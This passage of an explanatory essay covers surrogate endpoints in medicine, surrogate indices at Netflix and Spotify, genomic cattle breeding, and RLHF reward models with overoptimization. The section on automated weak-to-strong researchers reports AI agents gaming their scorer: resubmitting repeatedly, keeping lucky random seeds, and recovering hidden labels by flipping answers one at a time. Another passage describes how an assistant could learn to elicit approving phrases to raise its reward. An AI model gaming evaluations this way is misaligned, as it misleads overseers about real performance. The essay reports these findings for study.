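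Researchers first suspected the drug's known tendency to raise blood pressure. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This comparison is also between patients, so it doesn't fully rule out blood pressure as a cause. Researchers also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

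The other possibility was that the extra HDL did not work normally, as Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) explains. In that case, the drug raised HDL levels without providing the benefit usually associated with them. Later evidence gives this some support, since evacetrapib, another CETP blocker, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 patients without reducing heart attacks and strokes. This suggests that raising HDL in this way does little good, though it doesn't explain the deaths on torcetrapib.

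### Testing the surrogate itself

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the real outcome. To check this in practice, researchers have to show that the treatment affects both the surrogate and the outcome, that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and that

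P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. The equation means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, learning whether they took the drug doesn't change your estimate of their risk. If two patients have a blood pressure of 130, and one of them got there by taking a drug, they must be equally likely to have a stroke. This condition fails in the paradox example because a treated patient faces an extra 2.5% risk of death at any value of the surrogate.

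The equation is hard to confirm because researchers have to show that no difference remains, and a small trial may find none only because it had too few patients to detect one. Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value also gives up the benefit of random assignment. A treated patient with a reading of 130 may have started at 140 and had years of damage that an untreated patient with the same reading did not have.

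A different test compares whole trials. In 2000 the statisticians Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues set out a standard form of it, which uses the results of many randomized trials to fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

Suppose four drugs lower blood pressure by 3, 5, 8 and 10 points, and reduce heart attacks and strokes by 6%, 10%, 16% and 20%. The results lie exactly on a line, so a new drug that lowers blood pressure by 6 points should reduce heart attacks and strokes by 12%. If the reductions had been 15%, 0%, 20% and −5% instead, the effect on blood pressure would explain only 13% of the variation in those reductions. That could happen even if, within every trial, the patients with lower blood pressure had fewer strokes.

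This test comes much closer to what a drug developer wants to know, but researchers must finish many long trials that measure the real outcome before a surrogate can save time in later ones. In myeloma, two groups pooled earlier trials and linked the absence of detectable cancer cells to a longer time before the disease got worse, a measure that is itself a surrogate for survival.

Even a good fit between a surrogate and patients' outcomes describes only the treatments and patients in those trials. LDL became an accepted surrogate mainly through evidence from drugs that lower it differently than torcetrapib does. *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* notes that the correlation between surrogates and patients' outcomes varies substantially between cancer types. A surrogate's failure doesn't always generalize either. *Flecainide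 in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have applied CAST's result to heart conditions the trial never studied.

### Two surrogates that worked

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is a good surrogate endpoint for trials of HIV drugs. Researchers usually count the patients who have fewer than 50 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood after 48 weeks, instead of waiting years to see who develops AIDS or dies. The virus causes the disease, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so nearly all of their benefit comes from lowering viral load. Viral load doesn't measure harm to the liver or kidneys, so researchers have to monitor that separately.

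Comparisons between trials support using blood pressure as a surrogate for cardiovascular events. In 2021 the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 48 trials with about 345,000 participants and found that lowering blood pressure by 5 mmHg cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%. Drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways have shown this benefit, so it is less likely to come from some other effect of one drug.

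A surrogate that predicts strokes well, such as blood pressure, can be a poor guide to another outcome that patients care about just as much. In a large American trial called ALLHAT, patients on the drug doxazosin had blood pressure nearly as low as patients on an older drug, but were about twice as likely to develop heart failure. The investigators stopped giving doxazosin in 2000.

### How surrogates perform under accelerated approval

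The AIDS crisis also led the FDA to create accelerated approval in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company then runs a confirmatory trial. The FDA granted 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021.

The time saved is valuable. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report Merck's claim that its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner. They also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each.

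Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 uses (43%).

The FDA nevertheless gave 29 of the 46 uses regular approval, at least nine of them without proof of either benefit. Of those 29, the drug had extended survival in 14, according to RAPS (2024), a society of drug regulation professionals. Companies or the FDA withdrew another ten uses, and seven were still undecided.

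*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers three decades of cancer approvals and finds a similar rate. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed that patients lived significantly longer. Only 35 reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

These figures probably understate how many of the drugs help. A trial may be too small to detect a modest gain, and when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows, the difference in survival shrinks. Failure to prove a benefit is therefore weaker evidence than CAST's proof of harm. Still, for more than half of these uses, patients had no better evidence than the surrogate after five years.

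Often the confirmatory trial doesn't measure the real outcome either. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs with accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. Liu and colleagues found that the FDA based 21 of 48 conversions to regular approval on the time before a cancer grew or the patient died, and 19 on survival. Checking one surrogate against a slightly slower one can expose noise in the first, but it won't reveal a flaw they share.

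Many of the trials also came late or not at all. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), companies had not completed confirmatory trials for nearly half of the uses that gained accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales, and patients who can already get the drug have less reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo.

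Congress tightened the rules in late 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in which three of the FDA's advisers resigned. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and can withdraw a failed drug faster. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days. In January 2025, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* proposed that "under way" should require a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and patients already enrolling. The FDA had still not published final guidance on accelerated approval in May 2026, according to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* by the industry adviser Partha Anbil (2026).

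Other changes go in the opposite direction. The myeloma policy would add a faster surrogate, and in June 2026 the FDA proposed relying more often on one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two it had previously expected. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as turning an exception into the normal approach. The rule that accelerated approvals must have a confirmatory trial also doesn't cover many approvals based on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026) reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates.

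Better rules help only if regulators act on the results of confirmatory trials. In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it made patients produce a shortened form of a missing muscle protein. The confirmatory trial then failed on its main measure, a test of how well patients could move. As Anbil recounts, a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers, and in 2024 the FDA granted full approval and extended the treatment to more patients. The FDA restricted its use in 2025, after two patients died of liver failure.

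### What carries over to trained models

Developers can use medicine's method of comparing trials to check almost any fast proxy, including the reward models many of them train on human ratings. The campaign could try twenty styles of conversation on randomly chosen voters, instead of asking whether good scripts tend to score well, and test each voter's understanding that day and again three months later. If the styles that most improve the first result also most improve the second, the quick test is a reasonable guide to similar new styles. One round would take three months, but the campaign could then use the quick test many times.

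Medicine's failure rates don't carry over directly to machine learning, because researchers select drugs much less heavily on the surrogate. Chemists may screen a million compounds in the laboratory, but only a handful reach patients, and nobody adjusts a drug millions of times to improve its effect on extra heartbeats. CAST tested three drugs, whereas R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts that were scored by its reward. The harm from encainide was an accident that doctors had failed to notice, but a training algorithm reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including harmful behaviour. So a surrogate that is safe enough for judging a few drugs may be unsafe as a reward, just as the campaign's questionnaire was safer for choosing among ten scripts than among 1,000.

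Unlike a drug, a model keeps changing after its trial, so the campaign would occasionally have to repeat its three-month comparison with conversations from the latest model. But the campaign could replace a bad model within a day, which a drug company can't do with a bad drug.

Medicine's main advantage is that its most important outcome, death, is easy to recognize. Deaths take time to accumulate, but the count is hard to dispute, and 63 deaths against 26 were enough to overturn a belief supported by strong evidence and a plausible mechanism. A goal such as living a good life has no equally decisive later measurement, so a harmful proxy could stay in use as long as its scores kept improving.

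One response is to measure more than one early signal, since harm that a drug or a model causes by another route may show up in another measurement. Economists have developed surrogate indices, which combine many signals into one prediction. But additional measurements can also miss the harm. Besides the extra heartbeats, CAST's investigators recorded fainting, heart failure and several other problems, and none of these differed between patients on the drugs and those on placebo.

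## Predicting slow outcomes from early signals

Researchers build a surrogate index by fitting a model that predicts the late outcome from early signals, using old records that contain both. They then use the index to judge new treatments whose late outcomes aren't known yet.

Suppose the campaign has records of 10,000 past conversations. Each shows how the voter did on a quiz that day, how many questions the voter asked, and how well the voter understood the election three months later. A regression on these records finds that each extra point on the quiz goes with half a point on the later test, and each question asked goes with two points. The campaign then tries a new script on randomly chosen voters. It raises quiz scores by 4 points, but voters ask one question fewer on average. The predicted effect on the later test is

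0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 0

Judged by the quiz alone, the script would look like an improvement.

### The surrogate index and its assumptions

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the general form:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

effect on Y = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand, such as age. The first line comes from the old records, and the second from the new experiment. The old records don't have to show who received which treatment.

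The method needs a fair comparison in the new experiment, which random assignment provides. It also needs two stronger assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy applies Prentice's condition to the whole set of signals, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome only through them. Comparability means that people with the same signals and background have the same average late outcome in the old records as in the new experiment.

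Using more signals makes surrogacy more plausible. Smaller school classes might raise pupils' later earnings by improving their mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test would measure only one of these. Athey and colleagues also give the example of a shop that learned from informative advertisements that people who click are often buyers. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making people want the product. Measuring time spent on the shop's website as well would help to identify such an advertisement, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave.

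If the treatment appears only in one dataset and the late outcome only in the other, researchers can't check these assumptions without running an experiment and waiting for the late outcome.

When comparability fails, the size of the error depends on how far the treatment moves the signals. Suppose each extra quiz point goes with 0.5 extra points on the later test in the old records, but only 0.3 under the new scripts. Predictions based on the old records then overstate the test gain by 0.8 points for a script that raises quiz scores by 4 points, and by 6 points for a model trained until quiz scores rise by 30 points.

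### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

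The team set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to predict them. They fitted the index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They then applied it to the first few quarters in Riverside. For comparison, they calculated a simple estimate that assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect so far (standard error) | Surrogate index (standard error) |
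|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the true answer, while the simple estimate was nearly double the true answer. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, which had a large effect at first, but the effect faded. The index discounted these early jobs because it used records from the other counties, which showed how well early employment usually predicts employment years later. It was similarly accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

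The first rows of the table are less encouraging. After one quarter the index gave 1.1 points, which was badly wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. The standard error accounts for chance variation between people but not for the failure of an assumption. An analyst in 1990 could not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues know this because they had all nine years of data, and they suggest building a public library of indices that have already matched long-term results.

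With the full data, the researchers could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy seemed to hold with six quarters of signals, because knowing whether someone was in the programme then added almost nothing to predictions of their later employment. Comparability failed. Employment over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a difference roughly three times its standard error. The estimate of the programme's effect was probably still accurate because a difference that lowers everyone's later employment equally cancels out when researchers compare the treated group with the control group. A difference in how strongly early employment predicts later employment would not have cancelled out.

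If we don't assume surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so nearly all the precision comes from that assumption. A newer analysis of GAIN, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), found that adding earnings and welfare receipt to the employment records brought the estimate closer to the truth, which supports using several kinds of signal.

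### Netflix and Spotify

Online platforms have a similar problem with a shorter delay. They test changes by showing different versions to randomly chosen users, usually for a couple of weeks, but care about what those users do months later.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed 200 Netflix tests covering 1,098 altered versions of its recommendation system. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict each version's effect on that measure over 63 days. The statistical conclusions from these predictions matched those from the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. But a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time.

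The figures for launches are more useful. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day result, and none was significantly harmful. Using the index would have caught only 65% of the versions that should have been launched. But Netflix could run up to four times as many tests if each took two weeks instead of two months, so it could find about 2.6 times as many good versions in a year (4 × 0.65), provided its engineers had enough equally good ideas to test. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, which makes the prediction easier than for an outcome that starts later.

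Spotify went further and put a prediction into the system that chooses what people see. Its older ranking of podcasts aimed at the chance that a user would try a new show. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes the replacement, which also takes account of the listening habits that follow, and reports a large rise in habitual listening to the recommended shows. For a show the user hasn't tried, the score is

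P(user tries the show | user sees it) × expected days of listening in the next 60

A show that 10% of users try and then play on 3 days scores 0.3, while one that 5% try and then play on 12 days scores 0.6.

This created a new difficulty, because nobody could know the 60-day figure for a show released last week. The system gave all such shows the same default value. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) replaced the default with a prediction that improves daily as listeners return or don't. The model learned from complete 60-day histories of older shows how well each early day's data predicts the 60-day figure.

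In a two-month test, each recommendation of a recent show that users saw led, on average, to over 50% more days of listening than under the system that waited. Across the whole shelf of recommendations, the increase was 7%. Users tried slightly fewer new shows, so this result would have been scored as a loss if the system had been rewarded for first tries.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for choosing which customers a business should target to keep them from leaving. Rules optimized on an index that predicted 18-month revenue did better than rules optimized on one to six months of revenue, which had no detectable benefit.

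### When early and late results disagree

The newest assessment, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, mostly people who run these tests. The experts largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run, and that the early value of the metric they care about is often hard to beat as a predictor of its long-run value. They also admitted that systematic public evidence for this is scarce. Teams usually stop a test that is going badly, so few long experiments show what happens after a bad start.

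One of the exceptions they named, content quality, matters a lot here. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off the parts of its ranking that penalized clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube instead demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

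Quality is harder to measure than clicks, and the short test was misleading about quality in both cases. A predictor trained on enough cases like these could learn to give weight to quality, but there are few of them. Estimating an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and most platforms have too few. They can instead fit the index to ordinary user records, but people with more free time are more active both now and later, whatever the platform does. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

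One participant described how a good index can become unreliable. A platform notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer means that the user likes the product.

### Breeding cattle from their DNA

Dairy breeding is a much larger trial of the same idea. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters, which meant waiting until they had grown up and calved. Genomic selection replaces most of that wait with a prediction. Breeders fit a model to animals whose DNA and performance records they already have, then read tens of thousands of DNA markers from a newborn calf and predict what its daughters will be like. The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009, and *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports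 that within a few years most breedings used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation.

The prediction for a young bull is less accurate than a test on his daughters (*Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*), but it comes years earlier. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) found that the average age of US Holstein bulls' fathers when the bulls were born fell from about seven years to under two and a half. By the formula for gain per unit of time, if accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and nothing else changed, progress would still be a little over twice as fast, since 0.7 / 2.5 is 0.28 and 0.9 / 7 is about 0.13.

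The measured gains are close to that. According to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), the yearly improvement in Holstein bulls on an index of lifetime profit rose from $40.33 in 2005–2010 to $79.20 in 2016–2020. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that yearly gains rose by 33% to 71% in three French breeds. French Holstein breeders accepted worse decisions so that they could make them twice as often. Generations became half as long while yearly gain rose by only a third, so each generation brought about a third less improvement than before.

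Before genomic selection, traits that were slow or hard to measure had done badly. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* compares ordinary Holsteins with a University of Minnesota herd bred without selection since 1964. In the selected cows, genetic merit for milk rose and fertility fell steadily, while neither changed much in the unselected herd. Selection had improved an easily measured trait at the expense of one that is harder to measure.

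Fertility is hard to select for because feed, weather and luck affect it far more than a cow's genes do. Longevity has the same problem, and breeders also have to wait for the cow to grow old. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that yearly gains in milk traits rose by 50% to 100% after breeders adopted genomic selection, while gains in traits such as fertility, lifespan and udder health rose three- to fourfold. Those traits had previously been barely improving or even getting worse.

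This is the best evidence so far that a learned predictor can narrow the gap between easy and hard measurements. But a fourfold rise from almost nothing may still be a small gain, and a change in which traits breeders chose to select for could explain part of it. Faster progress also increased inbreeding in Holsteins, whose average inbreeding coefficient in North America rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. *Genomic Analysis, Progress and Future Perspectives in Dairy Cattle Selection* notes that Montbéliarde and Normande cattle made faster progress without a similar rise in inbreeding.

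### What a predictor depends on

A model that predicts slow outcomes has to learn from many past cases whose outcomes are already known. Dairy breeders had records of many generations of daughters. Spotify had data on thousands of older shows, and when its researchers removed this history from their model in a simulation, the model did about as badly as one that waited 60 days. There is no comparable record for a rare decision, such as a change of constitution, or for a kind of AI system that has existed for only six months.

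The past relation between the early signals and the outcome also has to hold once people start using it to choose what to do. In cattle it has held fairly well, partly because a breeder can choose among calves but can't make a calf's DNA look better than it is. Reproduction reshuffles the markers, which weakens the link between a marker and a trait over the generations, but every young bull soon has daughters whose records are used to update the model. An AI assistant differs because its own words produce many of the signals. If voters who say "that makes sense" tend to do well on the test three months later, an assistant rewarded on the prediction can learn to get people to say it.

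Even an index that perfectly predicts a late outcome is only as good as that outcome. Netflix and Spotify predict how much people will watch and listen, which is closer to what users want than a click is but still a proxy. Fertility in cows was hard to select for, but farmers can easily record whether a cow is pregnant. There is also a decent test of a voter's understanding, but there isn't one for whether someone is living a good life.

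## Reward models learned from quick human judgments

People can often say which of two attempts is better even when nobody can measure the outcome. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

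### From choices to a score

Suppose the campaign shows raters two transcripts of conversations with undecided voters and asks which one did more to help the voter understand the election. The reward model reads each transcript separately and gives it a score r. Developers usually link scores to choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

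The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A leads by 1, it predicts 73%, and if A leads by 3, it predicts 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

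loss = −log P(chosen transcript preferred to the other)

over all comparisons. If A leads by 1 and the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores closer together. When raters choose A in 73% of similar comparisons, the average loss is lowest with a lead of about 1, so the scores settle there.

The policy then produces new conversations, and the reward model's scores replace r in the training rule, so nobody has to read the conversations.

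One transcript's lead in score over another reflects how reliably raters prefer it, not how much better it is. A trivial improvement that 95% of raters notice earns a lead of 3, while a major one that only 60% notice earns a lead of 0.4. The policy therefore gets more reward for improvements that are easy to notice than for important ones that raters often miss.

### The backflip

Two years before his post on hard-to-measure goals, Christiano helped show that this method could work with modern neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

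A reward for a backflip can be written by hand, although the researchers thought it unclear how anyone would do so. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compares its own method with a hand-written backflip reward taken from Christiano's team. The experiment therefore better supports the claim that specifying a backflip is harder than recognizing one than the claim that specifying one is impossible.

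People judged less than 1% of an agent's practice, which may take thousands of hours. For the Atari games in the same study, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. On eight simulated robot tasks with a known reward, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, it worked slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for any behaviour that usually led to success, so the agent didn't have to succeed before being rewarded.

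Some of the failures came from the data used to train the reward model. When the team collected all comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally forever. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

Other failures came from limits on what information the reward model used or what the rater could understand. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained the same robot to do a double backflip with 300 comparisons, but only with a reward model that took earlier moments into account, because one that scored each moment separately could not count the rotations. In the game Q*bert, an agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

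A backflip is unusually easy to judge quickly because everything that makes it good is visible within two seconds. Someone reading the transcript of a conversation with a voter mostly can't see how it affected the voter's understanding.

### Noise and shared error

A reward model is trained on raters' mistakes as well as their correct judgments. Whether it can judge better than the raters depends on how correlated their mistakes are.

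Suppose each rater picks the better transcript 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If 11 of them judge the same pair, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

A reward model can average over human judgments of many similar pairs, so it doesn't need 11 opinions on each one. Averaging works because independent mistakes mostly cancel out and the signs of real quality recur across pairs.

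Raters on a second panel always prefer a confident speaker to an accurate one, which leads all of them to the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs. On the other pairs, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7).

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 70% | 70% |
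| A majority of 11 is right | 92% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 83% |

The second panel's majority vote is almost always right on four-fifths of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Even with a thousand raters, the majority would be right on no more than 80% of the pairs, and so would a reward model that copied its judgments perfectly. The second panel's raters also agree with each other far more often than the first panel's, so a developer who judged raters by their agreement would choose the worse panel.

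### Can a student outdo its teacher?

A perfect copy of the raters can do no better than 80%, but an imperfect copy might if it learned their good judgments but not their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

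They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

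If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and that model, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, a student based on GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Results improved when the student was also rewarded for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap.

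Results were worst for reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two answers people had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size had helped with chess but made no difference for reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

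*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, when the task is to predict a number, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount that the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. The student improves on the teacher because it can't reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues likewise found that students did better when the teacher's mistakes were harder to imitate.

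That is discouraging for training on human ratings, because a preference for confident answers is a simple pattern and probably easy to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which could make people's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. The "correct" labels in their reward-modelling test were also people's choices, so even a PGR of 1 would only have meant matching a model trained directly on those choices, including any mistakes the raters shared.

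### Automated researchers close the gap, on one dataset

Newer results look much better at first. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, search for better ways to train a student on a weak teacher's labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

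Many of their methods relied on what the student had already learned in pretraining. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted the student's existing grouping of the examples. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each kind of example and gave more weight to the student's predictions where the teacher was unreliable. Poor labels may be enough to bring out knowledge the large model already has.

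The 0.97 figure is probably too optimistic. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the ones that happened to score well. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

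They then tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming data. The best one worked on both, while the other failed on programming. Applying one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that a better way of drawing out the model's own opinions would have helped.

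The agents could search quickly because a program compared every attempt with the correct labels. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would also help on problems where nobody has such labels, but without labels nobody could calculate a PGR to check whether it had helped. A developer would have to trust that the method carries over, and its results on new data have been mixed so far.

### What happens when the policy pushes harder

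Like the campaign's questionnaire, a reward model can fail on the extreme outputs that a search finds. Researchers call the loss of quality over-optimization. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

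They measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the original one with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and worked with its square root, d. In the simplest method, the policy writes n answers to each question and the proxy picks the best. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

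Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fits is R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d). Both rise, reach a peak and then fall. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives:

| Answers the proxy chooses from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
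| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The peak is at d = α / 2β, or 2.5 in this case, and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score has no sign that anything is wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors that follow a bell curve would slow the rise in the gold score but not cause it to fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the search moves away from the kind of answer the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen this in other experiments.

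Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping early. More capable policies did not exploit the proxy more, which the team had not expected. But none of the policies could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

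Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

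### How much more data helps

The most recent measurements concern the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from the original, measured by KL divergence. Either too little data or too little optimization can be the limit. A developer should therefore let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the data grows. Moving less wastes some of the data, and moving more risks over-optimization.

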